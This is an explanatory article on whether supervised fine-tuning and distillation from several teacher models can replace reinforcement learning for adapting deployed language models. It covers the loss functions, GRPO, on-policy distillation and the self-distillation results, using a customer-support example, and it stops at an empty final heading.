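# Can supervised fine-tuning on several teachers' outputs replace reinforcement learning when adapting deployed models?

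## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Suppose a firm uses a language model to answer customers' support messages. The model writes fluent replies, but it approves refunds that the firm's rules forbid and sometimes looks up the wrong order. The firm wants the model to do better on these tasks without getting worse at others. Rewriting the prompt helps up to a point. After that, the firm has to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. There are two main ways to do this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce answers that someone or something else has supplied. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

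If stronger models can supply the answers, a firm might fine-tune on the outputs of several of these "teachers" instead of running RL itself. That wouldn't show that RL is unnecessary, because the teachers may have acquired their abilities through RL.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step there is a state s, which consists of the prompt and everything written so far, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Write π(a|s) for the probability of token a in state s. (In the vocabulary of RL, π is the policy and the choice of a token is an action.) SFT takes a given answer, computes for each of its tokens the loss

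−log π(a|s)

and adjusts the weights to make that loss smaller.

Suppose the answer "Refund approved." is split into three tokens, "Refund", "approved" and the full stop, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11, which add up to 3.10. Most of the loss comes from "approved", the token the model least expected, so most of the correction goes there too. The sum also equals −log(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9), so lowering it raises the probability of the whole answer, which is 4.5% before training. According to No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), when the average loss falls from 2.3 to 1.8, the typical probability of the right token rises from about 0.1 to 0.165.

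Developers use the same loss in pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The main difference, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, is that SFT usually computes this loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the model learns how to respond. Lambert estimates that a single domain can require as few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, while a general-purpose assistant requires about a million prompts.

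The SFT loss doesn't depend on whether the teacher's answer is right. If a teacher wrongly approves a refund, SFT raises the probability of that mistake. Someone has to check the answers before training or accept the errors.

### Reinforcement learning

For RL the firm supplies prompts and a way of scoring. The model writes a complete attempt, called a rollout, including any order lookups along the way. A verifier, which can be a program, another model or a person, then gives the whole attempt a reward R: 1 if the refund decision follows the rules, say, and 0 if it doesn't. In its plainest form the update is

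change in weights ∝ R · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where t runs over the tokens of the attempt. The term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights so that token aₜ becomes more likely. SFT moves the weights in exactly this direction as well. What RL changes is the text, which now comes from the model itself, and the multiplier, which now depends on how the attempt turned out.

The justification takes one step of calculus, which Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The goal is to maximise the expected reward J, averaged over the model's own rollouts. The reward may come from a compiler or a database query, and nobody can differentiate those. But if p(τ) is the probability of a rollout τ, then ∇p(τ) = p(τ) ∇log p(τ), and this identity turns the gradient of J into another average over rollouts:

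∇J = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

This is the policy gradient, which a trainer can estimate by sampling rollouts and scoring them, without knowing how the reward is computed. The order database's replies also affect the probability of a rollout, but they drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the model's weights.

The gradient estimate is noisy, especially when most rewards are 0 or 1. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward for that prompt, from each attempt's reward. This reduces the variance of the estimate without changing it on average. The difference is called the advantage, and training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

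Methods differ mostly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual choice, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets rid of the second network and compares attempts with one another. The model writes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and the attempt with reward rᵢ receives the advantage

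Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With four attempts and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. GRPO therefore makes a correct order lookup less likely along with the rest of a failed attempt, and it takes many rollouts to separate the useful part from the harmful part. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy.

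*DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts, for each training step of the reasoning model R1. The rewards on reasoning tasks came from simple rules that checked whether the final answer was correct, whether code passed its tests, and whether the output had the required format.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The word has two senses, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 7*, and each requires something different from the teacher.

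In everyday use, distillation means SFT on text that the teacher wrote. The teacher answers the firm's prompts and the student trains on the answers. Multi-teacher SFT does this with a fixed collection of answers from several teachers, and needs only the text of those answers.

The older, technical sense involves the teacher's probabilities. Write q(a|s) for the probability that the teacher gives to token a in state s. The student then trains on the loss

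−Σₐ q(a|s) log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary SFT is the case in which q puts all its weight on the one token that appears in the text. The full list carries more information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the example of an image classifier looking at a BMW: it gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and the ratio reflects how the classifier generalises. They averaged ten speech-recognition models and distilled the average into a single model of the ordinary size. Accuracy on short frames of sound was 58.9% for one model trained the usual way, 61.1% for the ten together and 60.8% for the distilled model. The student thus obtained 1.9 of the 2.2 points on offer, a recovery of about 86%.

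A student model can be trained to match its teacher's probabilities token by token, but matching them over whole answers takes too much computation because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) avoided this problem in machine translation by having the teacher produce one high-probability translation of each sentence and training the student on it as ordinary data. For German to English, a single such translation carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

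Text is also easier to transfer between models than probabilities. Comparing probabilities token by token normally requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and Lambert thinks this is partly why the technique works best within one developer's family of models.

### Two directions of difference

When a student can't copy its teacher exactly, it matters how the training measures the gap. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and comes in two directions:

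forward KL: KL(q‖π) = Σₐ q(a|s) log [ q(a|s) / π(a|s) ]

reverse KL: KL(π‖q) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / q(a|s) ]

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it penalizes the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't.

Suppose a customer is owed a refund, and the teacher continues "Your refund is" with "approved" at probability 0.49, "complete" at 0.49 and "denied" at 0.02. One student gives each word a probability of one third. Another gives "approved" 0.96 and the other two words 0.02 each. The first student is much closer to the teacher by forward KL (0.32 against 1.24), although it denies a valid refund a third of the time. The second is closer by reverse KL (0.58 against 0.68).

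SFT on a teacher's text minimizes the forward KL divergence between teacher and student, because the expected loss equals that divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which the student can't affect. With several teachers, the pooled answers are a sample from a mixture of their distributions, so SFT pushes the student to cover the full range of the teachers' outputs. How much this hurts the student's performance depends on how much the teachers disagree and on the student's capacity.

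### Whose text the student learns from

Off-policy training uses text that another model wrote, while on-policy training uses text that the student writes during training. Suppose every teacher wrote "Refund approved", but the student begins its own answer with "Refund denied". No teacher's answer continues from there, so SFT on the teachers' text does not directly correct the student at that point. Such errors can compound over a long answer.

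On-policy distillation (OPD) keeps the teacher and changes the source of the text. The student writes an answer, and the teacher's probabilities grade each token of it. In a common version the grade is

log q(a|s) − log π(a|s)

which is positive when the teacher thinks the token more likely than the student does. The grade can go where the advantage goes in the policy gradient, so OPD runs on much the same machinery as RL. It yields a number for every token where GRPO yields one for the whole attempt. Averaged over the student's own tokens, the negative of this grade is the reverse KL.

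The source of the text and the direction of the KL are separate choices. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites GKD as a method that varies both. The survey also distinguishes "off-policy" from "offline", which means learning from a fixed collection. Answers that the student generated last week were on-policy then, but they become off-policy as its weights change. Having a teacher grade them again updates the grades, but the answers still come from an older version of the student.

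Rejection sampling is a compromise between SFT and RL. A model generates several answers to each prompt, a verifier discards those that fail, and SFT on the remainder does the rest. *DeepSeekMath* puts the whole family into one formula, in which each method multiplies ∇log π(a|s) by a weight and the methods differ in that weight and in who wrote the text. OPD fits the same pattern. Leaving aside penalties and limits on step size, the scheme looks like this:

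| Method | Who writes the answers | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' outputs | The teachers, beforehand | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, then SFT | The starting model, beforehand | 1 if the answer passes, 0 if it fails |
| Online rejection sampling | The model as it stands during training | 1 if the answer passes, 0 if it fails |
| GRPO | The model as it stands during training | The attempt's advantage, positive or negative |
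| OPD | The student as it stands during training | The teacher's grade for that token |

Rejection sampling never pushes a wrong answer down. It only declines to copy it.

### Three kinds of teacher

A teacher may be a specialist, meaning a copy of the student's own base model that was trained with RL in one domain. The support firm could train one specialist on refunds and another on order lookups, then distil both into the model it deploys. Specialists' probabilities are easy to use because they share the student's tokens and started from the same weights, but training them still requires RL.

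When most people talk of distillation, they have in mind a teacher that is larger than the student or unrelated to it, and that another developer has usually already trained with RL. In DeepSeek's own experiment, a 32-billion-parameter student fine-tuned only on text from R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while RL applied directly to a base model of that size reached 47.0%. R1 itself had been through a great deal of RL. Access to such teachers can be difficult. Lambert observes that closed services stopped returning their models' full reasoning, which led people to use teachers with downloadable weights.

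The student can also teach itself if the teaching copy has extra information. The firm might put the correct refund decision into the prompt, record the model's probabilities, and then train the model to produce the same probabilities without that information. Researchers call the extra information privileged because the deployed model won't have it. This method doesn't require a stronger model, but it does require useful information to add to the prompt. It is one form of self-distillation, a term that also covers training a model on its own filtered answers or on RL-trained copies of itself, so results for one form may not apply to the others.

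### A short history

Hinton and colleagues gave distillation its name and its usual form in 2015, and Kim and Rush extended it to whole sequences of text a year later. RL became a standard part of training assistants with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three stages: SFT on human demonstrations (about 13,000 prompts), training a reward model to predict human rankings (33,000 prompts), and PPO against that model's scores (31,000 prompts). Human raters preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 gave RL a central role. Its forerunner R1-Zero, trained with RL and no SFT, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during training, and R1 itself alternated SFT and RL. According to *Frontier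 Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), several leading developers, including Xiaomi and DeepSeek, had begun by 2026 to train separate specialists with RL and then distil them into one model. One reason was that RL on mathematics, coding and tool use in a single run tended to improve one ability while weakening another.

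## Three positions on what teachers' outputs can replace

Developers who train specialists with RL and then distil them into one model still use RL for the specialists, but distillation replaces it in training the combined model. Arguments about whether teachers can replace RL are often confused because "replace" can mean at least three things.

The support firm could leave RL out of its own training run by fine-tuning its model on good replies collected from teachers. It would not need to build a reward for refund decisions. This would not replace any RL used to train the teachers.

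A developer could also keep using RL to train specialist models, but combine their abilities by distilling them into one model instead of running RL on all their tasks together. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most leading laboratories converged on some form of this approach in 2026.

The third position is that no model in the whole chain of teachers needs to have been trained with RL. This claim is much stronger than the other two, and evidence for them doesn't support it.

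### Filtered answers from good teachers are enough

The full argument for substitution is about firms that adapt a model someone else has built. It has three premises:

1. Repeated self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own best answers and then writes better ones, approaches what RL achieves.
2. RL is too expensive, and its feedback too slow, for most deployments.
3. Good teachers are available, and a firm can filter out their bad answers.

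The conclusion is that most firms, and smaller ones especially, should fine-tune on the filtered outputs of several teachers and leave RL alone.

Baseten, a company that sells model hosting and training, is the closest to a named defender of this position, though it doesn't argue for several teachers in particular. Its *When to use RL vs. SFT IRL* recommends SFT as the default for "90% of teams", a figure it offers as an opinion. It advises firms that can demonstrate the behaviour they want with reasonable effort to use SFT or one of its refinements, in which it includes distillation. It sees a case for RL when a firm can't demonstrate the behaviour but can easily check it, although the firm should first use the checker to filter training data for SFT. It says a firm that can do neither has "a product and data problem".

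Baseten's example of a task suited to RL is teaching a model to use a search tool. Nobody can write down the ideal query for every question a user might ask, but a firm can generate questions from known documents and reward any query that finds the right document.

One argument for the first premise compares how much information each method provides. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout, and reaches that maximum only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 5%, it carries about 0.29 bits. SFT gives the model a target at every token. Baseten estimates that this provides roughly n bits for an answer of n tokens, so an answer of 8,192 tokens would provide as much information as thousands of rollouts. But not all bits are equally useful. Much of what a student learns from a teacher's reply about a refund is how the teacher tends to phrase an apology, whereas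 the reward's single bit indicates whether the refund was handled correctly.

Baseten's *Iterative SFT (iSFT)* (2025) gives a procedure for building an SFT dataset from corrected attempts. A model attempts the task, and a grader, usually another model, explains what is wrong. A model then revises the answer until the grader accepts it. The accepted answer goes into an ordinary SFT dataset, and the cycle can start again. The advantage over rejection sampling is greatest on hard tasks. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, rejection sampling needs about 20 attempts for each usable example, while iterative SFT tries to repair the failed attempts.

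Baseten tested this on two products that write medical notes, one for dentists and one for emergency departments. With 25,000 training examples, a Qwen3-32B student reached 52–56% of the possible score when trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's unrepaired answers and 66–78% when trained on repaired ones. Repairing the answers helped a lot, but this isn't much evidence that self-distillation approaches RL. Gemini wrote, judged and repaired the answers, so the student wasn't learning from itself, and Baseten compared the method with plain SFT, not with an RL run. Baseten expects RL to need far more calls to the judge, but it bases this on the information argument.

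The support for using several teachers comes from Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), who found in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that carefully tuned SFT on three specialists' filtered answers matched MOPD in accuracy with far less computation. The teachers were RL-trained copies of the student's base model, which is the only sense in which this is self-distillation. The result is therefore about combining abilities that RL had already created. It doesn't show that a model can get those abilities by training repeatedly on its own answers.

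The substitution argument may hold without that premise. If the firm needs to get 95% of refund decisions right and SFT achieves that, the firm has little reason to pay for RL that would reach 98%. Cost and the availability of teachers can be sufficient reasons to replace RL with SFT, provided the teachers are good enough at the firm's task.

### Teachers can replace rewards if they grade the student's own attempts

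Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, and the Chinese electronics firm Xiaomi agree that a teacher can do the work of a reward. They object to training on a fixed collection of the teacher's text. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. One reward for a whole attempt gives no indication of where the attempt went wrong.
2. Teachers' text mostly covers situations that teachers get into, so a student trained on it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes.
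3. A teacher's probabilities can grade every token that the student writes, which deals with both problems.

Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines), compares on-policy distillation to a chess coach who grades each of a beginner's own moves. In this analogy, with RL the beginner learns only the result of the game, and training on a teacher's text is like studying a grandmaster's game, which is full of excellent moves in positions a beginner rarely reaches. Lu also cites earlier work in which student models learned a teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy. For a support firm, that could be worse than no improvement, because customers are less likely to notice a wrong answer about a refund when it sounds confident.

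*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Xiaomi, extends the idea to several teachers. It compares ways of combining specialists by whether every token gets feedback, whether the student trains on its own text, and whether separate teams can train the specialists in parallel. Running RL on all domains together, or on one after another, trains the student on its own text but has neither of the other properties. SFT on the specialists' text lacks only training on the student's own text. Averaging the specialists' weights allows parallel work but involves no token-level training. MOPD has all three properties, but the comparison was designed to introduce it, and these properties don't guarantee higher accuracy. In Xiaomi's own experiment, MOPD recovered 94% of the specialists' gains, against 82% for SFT on their text. The dispute with Xie and colleagues is over whether such a gap remains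 when the SFT is tuned properly.

Even if Xiaomi is right, teachers replace rewards only in the last stage of its method, after RL has trained the specialists. Lambert and Timbers therefore describe MOPD as a substitute for a single large RL stage at the end of training.

On-policy distillation uses much the same infrastructure as RL, so a firm that adopts it still has to generate rollouts throughout training and run any order lookups they involve. Ma and colleagues present this similarity as an advantage, which it is for a laboratory that already has RL software. A firm that wanted to avoid RL because it was difficult to run would no longer have to design a reward, but would still face much of the difficulty.

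Brown (2026), in *On SFT, RL, and on-policy distillation*, an essay written with the model Claude, argues that a teacher that grades a student's outputs should have had similar training to the student, as well as sharing its vocabulary of tokens. Otherwise the grades mostly reflect how the teacher would have phrased the answer rather than how it would have reasoned. A firm whose best teacher is a closed model from another developer may therefore be unable to use the method in its ordinary form. Baseten mentions recent attempts to get around this by using a closed teacher's preferences between whole answers, which don't require its probabilities.

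### New skill still comes from RL

On this view, distillation is a way of moving skill between models, and someone has to produce the skill first:

1. A student that learns by copying can't go far beyond its teachers.
2. A model trained with RL can keep improving for as long as a verifier can tell better answers from worse ones.
3. The teachers worth copying mostly got their skill from RL.

Brown gives the clearest explanation of why imitating teachers yields diminishing returns. Teacher data stays fixed while the student improves, so each further example teaches it less. In RL, the improved model generates the next batch of attempts, and its occasional lucky successes can contain strategies that no teacher supplied. Teacher data is therefore more efficient while the student is far behind, and RL becomes more efficient as the student catches up. Brown says this is why developers usually do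 SFT first and RL afterwards.

Brown thinks filtering doesn't remove the limit, because it can only select from answers a model has already written. Using several teachers would raise the limit, though. Suppose one teacher gets 70% of refund cases right, another gets 60% right, and their failures are unrelated. Keeping the correct answers from both would give the firm training examples for 88% of the cases and none for the other 12%.

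RL may not help with those cases either, since GRPO gets no signal from a case the student never gets right. The advantage Brown claims for RL is in cases where the student sometimes succeeds and a success can make the next one more likely. The number of hard cases like this has to be measured, and it will differ between firms.

In August 2026, Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* disputed the technology analyst Ben Thompson's claims that distillation was taking place during RL and that it was becoming more important to performance. According to Lambert, Chinese laboratories don't use the strongest American models as teachers during RL, because the cost would be too high and the gain too small. They use text from those models earlier, in SFT and the late stages of pretraining, to get reasoning started. They then go through a long process of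 generating more data, filtering it and running extensive RL. Lambert concludes that distillation is "becoming less impactful", since SFT accounts for a much smaller share of the improvement over the base model now that developers have scaled up RL.

Lambert follows the field closely but gives no measurements to support this judgement. The judgement is about distillation's importance relative to RL, which could fall as RL contributes more, even if distillation adds as much as it ever did. Lambert is also talking about developers trying to match models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and those developers have different needs from a firm that wants fewer mistaken refunds. Lambert thinks outside teachers are most useful when a model enters a new domain where the teacher is far ahead, which is a fair description of what many firms want from customisation. Lambert also acknowledges that distillation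 from a developer's own specialist models is playing a growing role.

Microsoft takes the firmest position against distillation. The first design principle in *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model of that name, is that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". Microsoft argues that distillation gets results faster but leaves a model without the "steerability and robustness" it needs for long RL runs. The company kept text written by language models out of pretraining as far as it could, and began RL with a model that had never seen examples of worked reasoning. The finished model scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. So a developer with Microsoft's resources can build a strong reasoning model without an outside teacher. It is harder to tell whether a distilled starting point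 would have held the model back, because that would take a second, comparable run.

Microsoft rules out distilling other companies' models, but it does distill its own. It trained three specialists with RL, combined them with SFT on their answers, and finished with a little more RL.

### Where the positions conflict

The positions are closer together than their slogans suggest:

| Claim | Filtered text is enough | The teacher must grade the student's attempts | New skill comes from RL |
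|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers can replace RL in a firm's own run | Yes, for most firms | Yes, but not through fixed text alone | Only up to about the teachers' level |
| Distillation can replace RL as the way to combine specialists | Yes, using fixed text | Yes, using MOPD | Largely yes; Microsoft does this, then adds light RL |
| Teachers can replace RL everywhere | Not claimed | No; Xiaomi makes its teachers with RL | No |

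Nobody here defends the claim in the last row. The disagreements that matter to a firm are about the first two, and they come down to several questions:

- **Can repeated SFT keep improving a model as RL does?** Brown's argument for a limit assumes that the source of the data stays fixed. In the loop that Baseten describes, the current model can write the first draft of each new batch, so the assumption may fail. That still leaves the question of when the gains stop.
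- **Can a model be its own teacher?** *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) treats this as a form of RL with denser feedback. Brown doubts that a model taught by a copy of itself with expert demonstrations in the prompt can get much beyond the demonstrations.
- **Do good specialists have to come from RL?** *Train4Merge* (2026) sets up a direct comparison. In each domain it pairs a teacher trained by SFT with one trained by GRPO, chosen to perform about equally well, and distils both kinds into students.
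- **Does the student have to write the text it learns from?** Xiaomi's results favour MOPD, while those of Xie and colleagues suggest that much of its reported advantage comes from weak tuning of the SFT it was compared with.
- **What makes an outside teacher useful?** It may not be raw ability. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to improve their SFT data by switching to the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one.
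- **What else does the student learn?** Lambert attributes Chinese models' habit of calling themselves Claude to training on Claude's text. A filter that checks only the refund decision would let that through. Rewards have side effects of their own: Microsoft AI found that AI judges tend to push a model towards longer answers.
- **Is RL bound to be expensive for a small firm?** Baseten points to separate groups of processors for generating text and updating weights, and to training runs that easily become unstable. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) blames the small market for customised models on the lack of a cheap and reliable training platform. It sells one, just as Baseten sells help with SFT. If such services take over most of the engineering, the cost argument for avoiding RL becomes weaker, though a firm would still need a trustworthy reward.

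## Does repeated training on a model's own best answers amount to reinforcement learning?

The case for fine-tuning rests partly on the premise that repeated self-distillation approaches what RL achieves. The simplest form of self-distillation is repeated rejection sampling, with no outside teacher. The support firm has its model answer past refund cases for which it knows the right decision, fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, and then repeats the process with the fine-tuned model.

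Repeatedly training a model on its own best answers is a form of RL under ideal conditions. The first update follows a policy gradient, and many rounds of a slightly softer version reach the solution of a standard RL problem. Real training departs from those conditions. In experiments on mathematics and counting problems, the method performed nearly as well as RL when the model generated fresh answers throughout training, but much worse when it generated them all at the start.

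### STaR, RAFT and ReST-EM

Researchers used this loop before RL on verifiable answers became popular. STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) has a model write out its reasoning for each problem and keeps the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes STaR as generating only one answer per problem, choosing the most likely token at each step. For difficult problems, STaR can put the correct answer into the prompt and ask for reasoning that reaches it. Each round of training restarts from the original pretrained model and uses the newly collected reasoning.

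RAFT (Dong et al., 2023) samples several answers to each prompt, keeps those with the highest reward, and trains the current model further on them. Random sampling can find correct answers that the model seldom writes. ReST-EM (Singh et al., 2024) runs a few rounds of sampling, pass-or-fail filtering and fine-tuning. "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two steps, which here are collecting successful answers and fitting the model to them.

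### The first update follows a policy gradient

Let p be the model's pass rate on a prompt x, which is the total probability it gives to correct answers:

p = Σ π(y|x), summed over the correct answers y

Taking the gradient of log p, and using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, gives

∇log p = (1/p) ∇p = Σ [π(y|x)/p] ∇log π(y|x)

The fraction π(y|x)/p is the probability of answer y given that the model has answered correctly, so the right-hand side is the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the model's correct answers. SFT on those answers first moves the weights in this direction. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is p, so the policy gradient is ∇p. For a single prompt, the first SFT step is therefore a policy-gradient step divided by the pass rate p.

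Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use this result to compare what several methods optimise. Plain policy gradient raises the average of p over all prompts, and rejection sampling raises the average of log p. GRPO, in an idealised form with very large groups, raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Raising p on any one prompt improves all three objectives, but they differ in how much weight they give one prompt relative to another.

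*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this difference as a weight on ∇p: 1 for plain policy gradient, 1/√(p(1−p)) for GRPO and 1/p for the log of the pass rate. At four pass rates the weights are:

| Pass rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Log of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |

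On this scale, filtered SFT gives far more weight to hard prompts than GRPO does. But the 1/p weight depends on averaging the correct answers separately for each prompt, and many trainers put every correct answer into one dataset. If the model answers two refund cases 100 times each, and gets one right 90 times and the other 5 times, the dataset contains 90 answers to the easy case and 5 to the hard one. A prompt's share of the data is then proportional to p, which cancels the factor of 1/p and leaves the plain policy gradient. To give hard cases the extra weight, the firm has to balance the number of answers per case or reweight the answers in the loss.

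The expected weight on a prompt also can't exceed the number of attempts, N. At a pass rate of p, it is (1 − (1−p)^N)/p. With eight attempts and a 1% pass rate, this is about 7.7 rather than 100, because most batches contain no correct answer to train on.

Extra weight on hard prompts isn't obviously better. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain pass rate, since a sufficiently flexible model would reach a pass rate of 100% under either. Real models have to make trade-offs between prompts, so the weight can matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports results for two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The paper's method, MaxRL, uses a weight close to 1/p. It matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets. In seven of eight settings, it was also more likely than both the base model and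 GRPO to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts.

However, MaxRL samples new attempts at every step and subtracts a baseline, which makes the tokens in failed attempts less likely. It is therefore not filtered SFT, and its results are evidence for giving hard prompts more weight within RL.

MaxRL also adds noise. If only one of 32 attempts succeeds, its average over successful answers rests on a single answer but counts as much as an average over 32. In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) shows mathematically that the best weight depends on this noise, the measure of success, and how readily each prompt's pass rate responds to training, and that it can be smaller than 1/p.

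### Many exact rounds solve a regularised RL problem

The result above covers only the first step. For a result about many rounds, suppose that the reward R can take several values, that the firm weights each answer by exp(R) instead of keeping or discarding it, and that the model can fit any distribution exactly.

In the first round, the weighted answers have a distribution proportional to π₀(y)·exp(R(y)), where π₀ is the starting model. SFT minimizes the cross-entropy between this distribution and the model, and the minimum occurs when the two are equal. So the new model is

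π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y))

The second round starts from π₁ and multiplies by exp(R) again. After k rounds,

πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(k·R(y))

Now compare this with RL. Trainers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, which means maximizing

E[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where the average is over the model's own answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. Define π* as the distribution proportional to π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β), and let Z be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

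β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and is zero only when π equals π*. So the best model is π*, which equals πₖ when β = 1/k. Three rounds of exact self-distillation give the same model as RL with a penalty of one third, and more rounds correspond to a weaker penalty.

As an example, take three possible replies to a customer. One makes the wrong refund decision and earns 0, another makes the right decision without explaining it and earns 1, and a third makes the right decision and explains it, earning 2. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. After one round the unnormalised values are 0.90, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.219, gives the second row of this table:

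| Rounds | Wrong decision | Right, unexplained | Right, explained | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With repeated training, the best reply goes from being the rarest to being nearly the only one the model gives. No teacher had to supply that reply, but the starting model had to give it some probability, because multiplying a probability of zero by exp(R) still gives zero.

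### Why real rounds fall short

Unlike the gradual weighting in this example, a pass-or-fail filter multiplies the probability of each wrong answer by 0 and of each correct answer by 1. One exact round therefore produces the starting model's distribution restricted to correct answers, and the pass rate reaches 100%. A second exact round changes nothing, because every answer already passes. The restricted distribution corresponds to RL with a vanishingly small penalty for departing from the starting model.

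In theory, then, one round of pass-or-fail filtering would be enough. In practice, people repeat it because each round is inexact and because they want the model to handle new cases as well as the ones it trained on. A better model may also solve some cases that the previous one could not.

**Prompts for which the model samples no correct answer contribute no data.** If a model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, 64 attempts will all fail about 53% of the time. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. But it samples the same prompt again later, when the model has improved, which a single round of filtered SFT never does. Davis and Recht note that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no policy-gradient method will solve the problem.

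Fine-tuning a model on its own best answers doesn't train it directly on its failures. Raising the probability of correct answers lowers the total probability of all other answers, but it doesn't single out the model's most common mistake. If the support model keeps applying last year's refund deadline, GRPO can lower the probability of replies that do so.

Leaving failures out has an advantage when the answers come from a fixed collection. The log probability of an answer has no lower limit, so an objective that rewards making failures less likely can keep improving while the model's performance collapses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing the failures as a simple solution that puts an upper limit on the objective and makes training stable. It lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM among the methods that do this.

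**The answers go stale.** The policy-gradient result holds when the model that wrote the answers is the model in training. After some updates this is no longer true. The new model's pass rate J can still be written as an average over the old model's answers:

J(π) = E[ R(y)·π(y)/π₀(y) ], with y sampled from π₀

For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio gives

J(π) ≥ E[ R(y)·(1 + log(π(y)/π₀(y))) ]

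On the right-hand side, training can change only the average of R·log π, and SFT on filtered answers increases this same average. In this sense, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes SFT as maximizing a lower bound on the RL objective.

The bound equals the true pass rate at the start and falls below it as the model changes. If training raises the probability of the only correct answer from 0.1 to 0.5, the true pass rate is 0.5 but the bound is only about 0.26. Sampling again from the new model closes the gap, which is a good reason to run several rounds. Qin and Springenberg instead propose an importance-weighted form of SFT that tightens the bound, and they report that it is competitive with more advanced RL algorithms. Their method applies to curated data in general, including data that doesn't come from the model itself.

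Fitting is inexact because one set of weights has to serve every prompt, so learning to handle one kind of refund can change how the model handles another. The filter can also let bad reasoning through. A refund decision has only two possible outcomes, so a reply that applies the wrong rule may still reach the right decision. SFT then trains the model on the wrong rule along with the decision. RL with the same verifier can also reinforce the wrong rule.

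### Comparisons with RL

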